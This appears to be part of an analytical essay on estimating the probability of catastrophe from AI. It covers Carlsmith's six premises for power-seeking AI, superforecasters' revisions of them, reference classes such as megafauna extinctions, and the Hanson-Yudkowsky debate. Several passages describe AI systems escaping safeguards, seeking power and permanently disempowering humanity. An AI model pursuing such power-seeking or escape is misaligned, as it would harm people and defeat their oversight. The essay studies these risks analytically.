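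| Failures needed for disaster | Risk if failures are independent | Risk if a race can weaken every safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.8% | 16% |
| At least three | 8% | 24% |
| At least two | 35% | 29% |
| At least one | 76% | 51% |

The shared cause makes the default-success figure twenty times higher and the default-failure figure a third lower. If the safeguards always failed together, both patterns would give 30%. Much of the difference between the patterns therefore depends on assuming that the safeguards fail independently, which neither side has much reason to do.

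Whether AI fits the default-success or the default-failure pattern is an empirical question. A single AI system behind four layers of protection resembles the default-success case, since it has to get past all four. But if companies release a hundred dangerous systems, each with an independent chance of about 0.8% of getting past every layer, the chance that at least one escapes is about 56%. That is close to default-failure reasoning, even though every system faces four safeguards. It also assumes that one escape is final. If people can recover from the first few escapes and improve their defenses, later systems will face better safeguards.

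### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considered one route to catastrophe, in which people build AI systems whose goals they can't control properly, and the systems take power because it helps them achieve those goals. He broke this route into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

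Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems would also make plans and understand what they could gain by having power over people. He put the chance of strong incentives to build them at 80%. The other 20% came mainly from the possibility that collections of specialized systems would do the same work without any one of them planning in this way.

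The third premise, alignment difficulty, is that building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways would be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive enough to use. Carlsmith gave this 40%. Developers choose systems by how they behave in training, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives, so he expected perfect alignment to be very hard. But developers only need a system that behaves well in the situations it will meet, and he expected ordinary testing to catch many problems before release.

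He then gave a 65% chance that such systems, once in use, would seek power in ways that caused more than $1 trillion of damage altogether. He expected smaller incidents to serve as warnings, but he was pessimistic about international coordination and thought the less responsible developers would go ahead anyway. He gave 40% to the next premise, that this power-seeking would grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so he didn't think damage on that scale would inevitably lead to a takeover. Finally, he gave a 95% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's broad sense, though he said he hadn't thought much about this premise.

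The total is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The total can double without a dramatic change to any single premise, for example if the first five rise from 65, 80, 40, 65 and 40% to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46%.

Because the calculation multiplies six probabilities, moderate changes in each one can change the total a lot. A geometric average of 46% across the six premises gives a total of 1%, an average of 61% gives 5%, and an average of 86% gives 40%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values that he thought reasonable, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day. The 5% loosely summarizes how he felt about the premises in 2021, but the calculation is useful because other people can see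 which premise they disagree with.

Carlsmith's estimate also combines an inside view with a rough base rate for detailed scenarios. He had a background sense that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways the people discussing them never considered. He tried to allow for this in his probabilities, though he admitted that he did so hazily. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it.

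### What the superforecasters said about the same premises

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's forecasting research, asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for each premise. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered alone. They and other superforecasters later discussed the questions on a shared platform, and everyone could revise their answers in May 2023. The last column of the table shows the medians of the final forecasts.

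| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can build the systems by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures: more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
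| Catastrophe: this is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six premises | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought the first half of Carlsmith's scenario was more likely than he did. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance that people will be able to build these systems, will want to, and will find safe versions much harder to make, compared with 21% from Carlsmith's figures. General doubt about AI progress therefore can't explain the superforecasters' low total. The two groups in the 2023 study also roughly agreed about AI progress, with both giving about a 90% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100.

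Multiplying in one more premise gives the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 2070, which is 14% with Carlsmith's figures and 10% with the superforecasters'. The two estimates are close, but the superforecasters reached theirs by expecting the dangerous systems to be more common and to do less harm than Carlsmith did.

Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ most on disempowerment, by a factor of eight. Carlsmith thought there was a 40% chance that power-seeking on that scale would end with humanity losing control, while the superforecasters put the chance at 5%. If they had accepted his 40% and kept all their other figures, the product would have risen from 0.2% to 1.7%.

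The final premise, that it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to replace humans in charge, adds a factor of more than two to the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. Unlike the earlier disagreements, this one depends partly on what you think makes a future good. Carlsmith thought the question was substantially one of philosophy or ethics, and said this made him less inclined to defer to forecasters. Without that premise, multiplying the remaining probabilities gives 5.4% for him and 0.5% for the superforecasters.

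These low figures for high-impact failures and disempowerment could be the result of base rates. In a footnote, Carlsmith lists the costs of some past disasters: about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, $770 billion for the Chernobyl nuclear accident and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. Even Chernobyl cost less than a trillion dollars, and Covid-19 cost far more without disempowering humanity. A forecaster who used such disasters as a reference class would think that a technological failure costing over a trillion dollars was unusual, and that a takeover after one was very unusual.

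An inside view could also produce the same figures, so readers can't tell from a probability of 5% which kind of reasoning is behind it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the earlier reviewers of Carlsmith's report, gave a total of 0.5%. He argued that people could correct a dangerous system fairly easily because it would appear in a world with many other powerful actors, and because cybersecurity, control over computing hardware and other AI systems would all help. This is an inside-view argument because it describes what would cause a takeover to fail.

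Written reviews may not reveal a good forecaster's skill. Carlsmith suspected that much of this skill lies in judging how much weight each consideration deserves, and he wondered how much of it people should expect to find in written arguments.

The medians also don't show how differently the superforecasters reasoned. In the first round, one of them gave only a 5% chance that the systems would be possible by 2070, but a 40% chance of disempowerment if events reached that stage. Another gave 90% for the systems being possible and 1% for disempowerment. Both put the total at 0.1%. New evidence that advanced AI was close would have raised the first person's estimate a lot and the second person's very little. For high-impact failures, the individual answers ranged from 0.001% to 100%.

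Carlsmith's earlier reviewers, most of them AI researchers or philosophers, differed even more. They used the same six steps, but their totals ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, so reasoning step by step doesn't commit anyone to a high estimate. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, some of them superforecasters, worked through Carlsmith's report section by section in a series of meetings. A reader of *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* pointed out that the group's figure of 25% was about ten times the estimate on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

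Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response to the superforecasters' low figures, because the written arguments he had read hadn't moved him much and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would find the risk lower than he did. But he reasoned that higher figures would have made him more confident, so low ones had to make him less confident. He called this outside-view evidence, though it is really deference to the superforecasters.

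### Do many steps make the estimate too low?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. An even chance at each stage would give Trump about a 2% chance of surviving all six. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky has used this forecast to illustrate what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies until the event looks almost impossible.

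Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so one unlikely success doesn't prove that the forecast was bad. The argument against the method is that forecasters can fail to condition each stage's probability on success in the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived the first three stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, so the chance of surviving the fourth should go up. The same is true in Carlsmith's argument. If AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions, the precautions were weaker than people hoped, which makes the next premise, disempowerment, more likely too. A forecaster who doesn't fully imagine being in that world will give disempowerment too low a probability.

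Carlsmith names two other ways the method can mislead. People may be reluctant to give very high probabilities to anything, in which case every extra premise lowers the total. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get a total above about 53% from six premises, even if all six are nearly certain. The method also leaves out other routes to the same result. For example, an AI system that a scientist built out of curiosity might seize power even if nobody had strong incentives to build one. Carlsmith accepted that his total was strictly a lower bound and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases.

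Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization known for its pessimism about AI, was among the reviewers who raised this problem. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* is favorable overall, and he agrees with the report's conclusion. But he thought the argument for *survival* was the one that needed many things to be true, which is default-failure reasoning. He reduced the six premises to three and gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Kokotajlo, who had similar worries, put the overall risk at 65%, although his answers to the six premises multiply to 44%.

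Carlsmith replied that fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. A forecaster who estimates the risk of a takeover in one step may forget that somebody has to want to build the system. He also tried shorter versions of his argument. With three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, the total was still about 5%. When he restated the six premises as ways for things to go well, he got a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, which is the same answer. He acknowledged that these checks are weak evidence, because he had become used to the six premises and was deliberately keeping his figures consistent.

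### Does a vivid story make each step too likely?

An experiment that Amos Tversky and Kahneman ran in 1982 raises the opposite worry. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though two events can't be more likely together than either one alone. This error is called the *conjunction fallacy*. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the whole story easier to believe.

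Explicit multiplication protects a forecaster from the strict form of this mistake, because the product of several probabilities can never be larger than the smallest of them. Someone who reads a gripping account of an AI takeover and then picks one number for the whole scenario has no such protection. But multiplication doesn't prevent a milder form of it. If a vivid story makes each of six steps look 20% more likely than it is, the final estimate will be three times too high, and if caution makes each step look 20% less likely, the estimate will be about a quarter of what it should be. Small errors compound like this as long as most of them are in the same direction.

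Good Judgment's survey asked forecasters whether their multiplied total differed from the probability they would have given directly, a question meant to detect the multiple-stage problem. In the May 2023 results, the superforecasters' direct median was 1%, while multiplying their medians for the six premises gives 0.2%. At first sight, dividing the argument into steps made their estimate five times lower.

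That reading has two problems. First, the product of the medians need not match the median total, since the person with the middle answer on one premise is usually not the person with the middle answer on the next. Second, the mismatch went the other way in the first round, when the product of the medians was 0.9% and the median total was 0.3%. The forecasters' individual answers are a better guide. Of the 21 who answered in the first round, 13 gave a total that matched the product of their own answers, apart from rounding, so most of them had probably just multiplied. Three gave a clearly higher total and one gave a lower one. Of the other four, three gave answers too vague to compare, and Carlsmith had averaged the fourth's from two sets of forecasts.

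Two of the three higher totals were much higher than the product of the premises. One superforecaster gave a total of 5%, although their probabilities for the premises multiplied to less than 0.01%. Another gave 15%, although theirs multiplied to 0.4%. They may have thought that the premises left out important routes to catastrophe, or they may have misread the conditions attached to each question.

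The other problem is that both fallacies would leave the direct estimate higher than the product. Multiplying could make the product too low, or a vivid story could make the direct estimate too high, so you can't tell from a gap between them which number to correct. To find out, you would need to ask people for both kinds of estimate on many questions that resolve soon, and then check which kind was more accurate.

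The superforecasters' total, though, is low mainly because they thought a takeover was unlikely even after a trillion-dollar disaster. The number of steps can't be the main reason, since even if they had been certain of the first three premises, multiplying their medians for the other three would give only 0.5%. They were also willing to use high probabilities. Their median for incentives was 90%, and several people gave 100% to at least one premise. If they made a mistake, it was probably about the takeover premise, perhaps because they didn't take in how bad things would already be by then.

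The multiple-stage charge is stronger against Carlsmith's original 5%. He multiplied six probabilities, all but one of them between 40% and 80%, so the result reflects several moderate doubts. If those were really one doubt about whether AI would be dangerous, he counted it several times. The vividness charge also applies to him, since he spent months working out a single scenario in detail among people who already found it plausible. His six probabilities don't show which influence was stronger.

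## Which reference class does advanced AI belong to?

Humans have never lived with advanced AI before, so forecasters who want a base rate for its dangers look to other cases. Rosenberg and colleagues list several that participants in the 2023 study used: the Industrial Revolution, the growth that new technologies brought in other periods, the extinctions that followed the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, and earlier scares such as the Y2K computer bug. These classes give very different rates.

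### One event, many classes

In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, the logician John Venn imagined an Englishman, John Smith, who has tuberculosis and is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both frequencies can be correct, but the first gives Smith a 10% chance of benefiting and the second gives him a 90% chance.

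The two figures already known don't give the rate for English people with tuberculosis who had made the move. A doctor might look for records of such people, but might find only four or five. Smith also has an age, a job and a family history, and every fact the doctor adds makes the class smaller, until it contains only Smith and the rate will be either 0% or 100%.

This is the *reference class problem*. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argued that it affects all the main accounts of probability, not only the one that defines probability as frequency, as many people had thought. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of numbers, but then the numbers give no guidance. If they instead require beliefs to match frequencies, they have to say which frequencies.

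Hájek concluded that probabilities are always relative to a condition. Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and his chance has no value independent of such conditions. This may settle what probabilities are, but it doesn't tell Smith which one to use when deciding whether to go.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that purely statistical tools can efficiently minimize the problem when someone predicts many individual probabilities at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can test which ways of grouping them give accurate predictions. Nobody can do this for the arrival of advanced AI, because it will happen at most once.

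### Four classes for AI

The table compares the classes that people use most often. The rates are rough, and the paragraphs below it explain where they come from.

| Reference class | What counts as a case | Rate of catastrophe | Assumption that makes the class seem apt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies | An invention that spread widely, such as electricity | 0.1% to 1% | People control AI and adopt it gradually |
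| Predictions of doom | A serious warning that civilization would end | None came true | The habits of mind behind earlier false alarms also produced the warnings about AI |
| Economic transitions | The spread of farming, the Industrial Revolution | None in two cases | AI will speed up growth, and people will share in it |
| Arrival of a more capable species | A group of animals that met humans | 0.2% to 5% by 2100 | AI will compete with people and outthink them |

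Skeptics in the 2023 study often compared AI with earlier technologies. One said that old technologies tend to stay in use longer than forecasters predict, because forecasters underestimate people's attachment to them. Another said that people need time to deploy any invention, including a lethal one that an AI system might design.

No technology has killed a tenth of humanity within five years. Laplace's rule gives about a 1% chance that the next one will do so if the forecaster counts a hundred past technologies, and about 0.1% if the forecaster counts a thousand. The estimate therefore depends on choices such as whether to count the steam engine, the steamship and the locomotive as one technology or three. Past technologies are a suitable reference class if AI remains a tool that does nothing until somebody uses it, but a poor one if AI systems pursue goals of their own.

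The skeptics also cited failed predictions of doom. One of them complained that the concerned participants spent too much time gaming out disasters in like-minded groups, and gave Y2K as an example of the result. When asked for the skeptics' best arguments, one concerned participant wrote that long chains of reasoning about vague concepts like "intelligence", with no direct evidence, are often wrong.

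The record of failed doomsday predictions is less reassuring than it looks. A correct prediction of human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so every such prediction in the history books has failed. Some warnings also lead people to prevent the disaster. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software before the year 2000, and historians still argue about what would have happened without the repairs. Most importantly, a bad record is a reason to ignore the warnings, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. A smoke alarm that goes off at random gives you no reason to leave the house, but it also gives you no reason to believe there is no fire. A forecaster who dismisses the warnings about AI still needs another way to estimate the risk.

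People on both sides cite the Industrial Revolution. Population and average incomes grew enormously as it transformed the world. The spread of farming is the only comparable earlier transition, and neither caused a worldwide collapse. Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance of disaster after two safe cases, but that figure mostly reflects how few cases there are.

The comparison also depends on who stands for humanity. Farmers displaced hunters over most of the world, and industrial societies then displaced farming ones. These transitions will look encouraging to someone who likens people in the age of AI to factory workers, but not to someone who likens them to the hunters.

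### The extinction record

The concerned participants preferred to compare AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species. One expected people to lose control of the planet to AI much as other mammals lost it to people, but didn't claim to know how this would happen.

Many large mammals died out in the late Pleistocene. *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents* (2004), by Anthony Barnosky and colleagues, counted more than 150 genera of animals heavier than 44 kilograms alive 50,000 years ago. At least 97 of them had disappeared by 10,000 years ago. The losses were about 88% in Australia, 83% in South America and 72% in North America, but only 36% in Eurasia and 18% in Africa. The climate was also changing, and researchers still disagree about how much of the loss people caused.

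To use these figures for AI, a forecaster has to convert them to the right period. If the North American extinctions took 2,000 years at a constant rate, the risk over any 77-year period, the length of time from 2023 to 2100, was 1 − 0.28^(77/2,000), or about 5%. A concerned forecaster could reasonably reply that AI would act much faster than Stone Age hunters, so most of the 72% belongs in this century, but that is a causal claim about AI and can't be drawn from the fossil record.

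The extinction rate for this class also depends on counting only large mammals. In *Has the Earth's Sixth Mass Extinction Already Arrived?* (2011), Barnosky and colleagues counted about 80 extinctions among 5,570 mammal species over the past 500 years. That is 1.4%, or about 0.2% per 77 years, less than a twentieth of the rate for large mammals in North America. People wiped out the mammoth's relatives while rats flourished. One skeptic in the 2023 study doubted that anyone would go to the trouble of killing every cockroach on Earth, since most live nowhere near a house. Humans breed slowly, like mammoths, but are numerous and live almost everywhere, like rats.

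A common explanation for Africa's low losses (18%, compared with 88% in Australia) is that its animals evolved alongside humans and had time to adapt, whereas Australia's met skilled hunters suddenly. If so, Africa is the better comparison if AI improves gradually over decades, and Australia is better if a vastly superior system arrives with little warning. A forecaster therefore needs a view on how suddenly AI will improve to choose between the two rates.

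The concerned participant who lowered an estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after looking at extinction rates used another reference class. Rosenberg and colleagues' main text describes it as non-human extinctions after humans arose, but their appendix says more exactly that the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other *Homo* species extinct was less bleak than the participant had expected.

The participant's evidence was probably about the causes or timing of the extinctions, since the Neanderthals and all the other human species are gone, but the Forecasting Research Institute removed the link to it for confidentiality. Neanderthals were few in number, lived through severe swings in climate, and shared Eurasia with *Homo sapiens* for thousands of years, during which the two groups interbred. A forecaster who had blamed *Homo sapiens* for the whole loss might reasonably blame them for less of it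 after reading about this history.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about reference classes in 2008, in blog posts that now form the first part of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and be enormously important, but they disagreed about whether a single AI system, written by hand, would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance of this below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

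Hanson began with a case he thought was similar to self-improving AI. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He understood earlier than almost anyone what such tools would look like, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Hanson thought that if any small group could improve itself into a commanding lead, this one had an excellent chance. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson thought the team never gained such a lead because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a self-improving AI system should be any different.

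Hanson's second class was much larger in scale. He had argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) that history is a series of abrupt transitions to faster growth, perhaps four so far: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. Extrapolating from these, he thought another might already be due and would be substantially overdue in a century. It would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to every month. An economy that doubles monthly grows about four-thousandfold in a year, so the outside view doesn't always imply that little will change.

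Yudkowsky replied that the best method depends on the problem. Engineers who understand every part of a system, such as a moon rocket, can calculate a result that nobody has seen before. He recommended the outside view for a project that resembles many earlier ones and attracts optimists, like Kahneman's textbook. But when the underlying causes change, people who try the outside view end up arguing about which cases are similar. He thought the best anyone could do then was to reason about causes and draw loose conclusions, without numbers, where the arguments strongly favored one side. He called this the *weak inside view*.

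Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the tendency of computer chips to double in power every couple of years. Human engineers produced this trend, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. If minds running a million times faster took over the design work, Yudkowsky expected progress to speed up, however long the old trend had lasted. Extrapolating that trend would assume that how fast the engineers think has no effect on how fast chips improve.

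A reader who commented on *The Weak Inside View* (Yudkowsky, 2008) objected that engineers already used computers to design the next generation of chips, and that each generation needed more machine intelligence just to keep up the same pace, because the remaining problems were harder. People had understood this only in hindsight, and the reader thought that those who planned around a cleverer prediction than the trend in chip improvement had fared badly. Yudkowsky answered that minds a million times faster than ours would do ten million years of thinking in a decade, yet extrapolating the trend would predict chips only a hundred times better. Both admitted that they had no systematic way to resolve the disagreement.

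Hanson rejected Yudkowsky's contrast between deep causes and surface similarities. He said that all reasoning ignores some details and should be judged by whether it ignores the right ones. The similar colors and textures of a hammer and a mask matter if you want to decorate a wall, but not if you want to carry the hammer in a toolbox. For AI, Hanson preferred concepts from the study of economic growth, because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades on many kinds of systems. Yudkowsky had worked out his own concepts, which few other people had used.

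Yudkowsky then asked how Hanson had chosen his reference class. He distinguished two ways to predict that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock. You can observe that other people who drank it died, or know enough biochemistry to predict what it will do to his nerves, even if nobody has ever drunk it. He argued that Hanson had grouped brains, farming, industry and AI because of a theory about what drives growth, and that calling all four "singularities" nearly settled the argument in advance.

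Hanson's readers also disagreed about which transitions belong on the list. One wanted to add multicellular life, sex, the first tools and writing. Another thought the next transition had perhaps already happened and was called the internet. A third defended Hanson's choice, saying that he was using the best data on productivity growth and that the extra transitions were hard to see in it. Someone replied that those transitions had happened before the data began.

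Yudkowsky's strongest example of a break with the past was the first molecule that could copy itself. Nobody could have predicted birds or squirrels by extrapolating from nine billion years of stars and rocks, but he doubted that he would have predicted them by thinking about causes either. The example shows that the outside view can fail completely, but it doesn't show whether the weak inside view would do any better. Yudkowsky couldn't think of a historical case where the two methods had conflicted in the way he described.

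Hanson's appeal to well-tested concepts has a similar limit. Economists tested them mostly on economies in which people did the thinking, and the dispute was about what happens when people no longer do. Hanson wasn't very confident in his own extrapolation, either. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of transitions didn't continue, Hanson put the probability of that at between a quarter and a half.

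### Is choosing a class already an inside-view argument?

Yudkowsky was right that a forecaster needs a causal theory to choose a reference class. Even Kahneman's team used one when they compared themselves with other curriculum teams rather than with every group that met on the same day of the week. They knew that writing, testing and approval cause delays and the meeting day doesn't. Every class in the table of AI comparisons depends on a similar causal assumption.

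The choice of reference class also affects how people apply the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Both groups in the 2023 study accepted this principle, but each had already placed AI in a different reference class, so they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was that AI would kill everyone, since humanity had lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned participants thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

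With the textbook, though, the choice of class and the theory behind it hardly mattered. Kahneman's team could have used curriculum projects, government projects or large writing projects, and would probably have learned from any of them to expect a long delay. But with AI, changing "large mammals" to "mammals" cuts the estimate by a factor of more than twenty. A forecaster can therefore test how much a base rate depends on an inside view by trying several plausible classes and seeing how much the estimate changes.

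Defenders of the outside view can reply that a reference class still constrains forecasters, because they choose the class but not the frequency. For example, the participant who looked up the other human species had chosen a class that seemed to support a high estimate, then found that the record supported a lower one. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates during the study gave the policy response to AI as their reason, so it was unusual to change an estimate because of a historical frequency.

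If a forecaster averages 0.1% from new technologies and 5% from large mammals, the result must fall between the two, whatever the weights. The skeptics' final median of 0.12% is just inside this range, but reaching it requires giving the mammals a weight of only about 0.4%, which is very confident for a choice that nobody can test. The concerned group's median of 20% is outside the range, so they can defend it only with an argument about AI itself, such as the claim that it would act much faster than human hunters did.

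However, the average is easy to manipulate. A forecaster who splits "new technologies" into electricity, chemistry and computing, and gives each class equal weight, will get a lower answer without learning anything new. The answer also depends on the method of averaging. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 5% is about 2.6%, but the geometric average, which treats a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease as equally large, is 0.7%. One concerned participant concluded only that the conflict between classes should make people doubt any extremely confident starting point. This applies equally to skeptics who gave a chance of one in a million and to anyone who is nearly certain of disaster.

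### Does either route justify a number?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that the search for a reference class fails. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argue that a probability should rest on past cases or on a well-supported theory. Insurers have records of millions of car accidents. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity without any past cases, because they understand orbits and impacts well enough. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor such a theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard their numbers as guesses that look more precise than they are.

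Tetlock has argued that forecasters can find reference classes even for events that seem to have no precedent, such as a country leaving the euro. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but argue that AI catastrophe is much further from any precedent than events like that. In their view, forecasters can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution about the main things they need to know, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

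They also don't think a forecaster's good record on other questions makes the estimate reliable, because the usual scores barely penalize exaggerating small risks. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Forecasting 1% when the true chance is 0.01% raises the expected score by (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001. Forecasting 51% when the true chance is 50% raises it by about the same amount. A forecaster could therefore overestimate the chance of every rare disaster a hundredfold and still have an excellent record.

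This objection applies to an estimate of 0.12% as much as to one of 20%, and a government that ignores AI risk because the estimate is low is still relying on an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. That works for cheap measures with other benefits, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to halt the development of a technology, because that decision depends on the size of the risk.

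*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a 2026 paper by Andrew Lohn published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes keeping numerical estimates but using more of them. Lohn separates randomness from ignorance. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you don't know which side will come up (randomness) or what is on the other three sides (ignorance).

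Only one side certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls *Belief*. Two sides certainly don't have one, so a star remains possible to a degree of 4/6, which he calls *Plausibility*. The two differ because you don't know what is on the three hidden sides. If you have to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. That treats the visible sides as a reference class for the hidden ones. If you instead gave each hidden side an even chance of having a star, you would say 42%. You can give Belief and Plausibility without choosing between these assumptions.

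Lohn applies this to the two groups' initial estimates in the 2023 study, 0.1% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned participants. He divides each person's view into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance, which add up to 100%. The probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against it. The figures below are his hypothetical example of how the groups could differ.

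| | Evidence for catastrophe (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned participants | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

In this example the groups find the case for catastrophe equally strong and disagree only about how much evidence there is against it, yet their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. This plausibly describes part of the dispute over reference classes. A skeptic counts the long record of harmless technologies as evidence that AI will be safe, while a concerned forecaster might think the record irrelevant. Lohn suspects that the real groups also differed about the case for catastrophe, since the concerned participants were impressed by what more intelligent species had done to others. Nobody asked the participants the questions that would settle this,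 so he recommends that policymakers ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side as well as how likely the outcome is.

The answers could change what an official concludes from the same testimony. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If each is ignorant about the rest, a standard rule for combining evidence gives a joint Belief of 32%, because both have some evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the remaining 85% and 80% are instead evidence against a catastrophe, the same rule gives about 4%.

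Lohn acknowledges that different rules for combining evidence can give different and sometimes paradoxical results, and that experts may be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility than probability because they have had less practice. Everyone knows that his die has six sides and can see that half of them are hidden, but nobody knows what fraction of the relevant facts about AI is missing. An expert who reports 99.8% ignorance instead of 50% is guessing at that too. An official who hears that a catastrophe has a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.85% has a fair description of how little anyone knows, but still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

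## Is reliance on base rates itself what goes with low estimates?

In the 2023 study, skeptics gave a lot of weight to how slowly the world usually changes, while some concerned participants thought base rates were little help in forecasting AI. This fits the idea that relying on base rates leads people to low estimates. But the two groups also had different jobs and social circles, and expected AI to take over the running of the world at very different times. Any of these differences could explain the low estimates, and the appeals to base rates might accompany those estimates without causing them.

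### What a test would need

To find out, a researcher would have to score how much each person relies on base rates, using something other than their forecast of AI risk. For example, the researcher could write thirty questions about lawsuits, elections and drug trials. Each would come with a base rate, *B*, and a file of details that on its own suggests a different probability, *C*. If a forecaster answers *F*, then

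*F* = *wB* + (1 − *w*)*C*

and *w* is the weight the forecaster puts on the base rate. Someone who ignores the file has a *w* of 1, and someone who ignores the base rate has a *w* of 0. The researcher could average each person's *w* over the thirty questions and check whether people with high averages give low probabilities of AI catastrophe.

Scoring rationales that forecasters have already written, with the probabilities removed, would be cheaper. The rationales should be about subjects other than AI, because a rationale about AI usually makes its author's side obvious.

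The study would also need enough participants. With 22, as in 2023, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual significance level only if the correlation is about 0.57 or stronger. With 85, the researcher has the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3.

Finally, the researcher would need to control for other differences between people, such as what they know about AI and whom they talk to. Expected timing is harder to control for, because someone may expect advanced AI to arrive late *because* earlier technologies took longer than people predicted. In that case, base rates lower the estimate partly by making the expected date later, and controlling for timing would hide that part of the effect.

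The evidence from the XPT and the 2023 study comes from comparing groups and reading the reasons people gave. Rosenberg and colleagues considered a detailed analysis of the groups' worldviews beyond their project's scope. They wanted to find out whether the same people would disagree about theoretical arguments in other debates, and whether trust in such arguments correlates with training, personality or accuracy.

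Participants' reasons give some support to the idea that relying on base rates goes with low estimates. One concerned participant told a skeptic that reference classes were less useful for AI than for most forecasts, so it was better to argue about AI directly. Another wrote that base rates would not be very helpful if AI made the economy grow by 15% a year. But when a survey at the end of the study asked about the main disagreement, three skeptics put the number of steps needed for extinction first. That is default-success reasoning, which a forecaster can do without base rates.

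### Recruitment and community

FRI recruited skeptics who, in the XPT, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and concerned participants whom it expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. The median AI expert in the XPT put the chance of extinction at 3%, and so would probably have fallen between the two groups.

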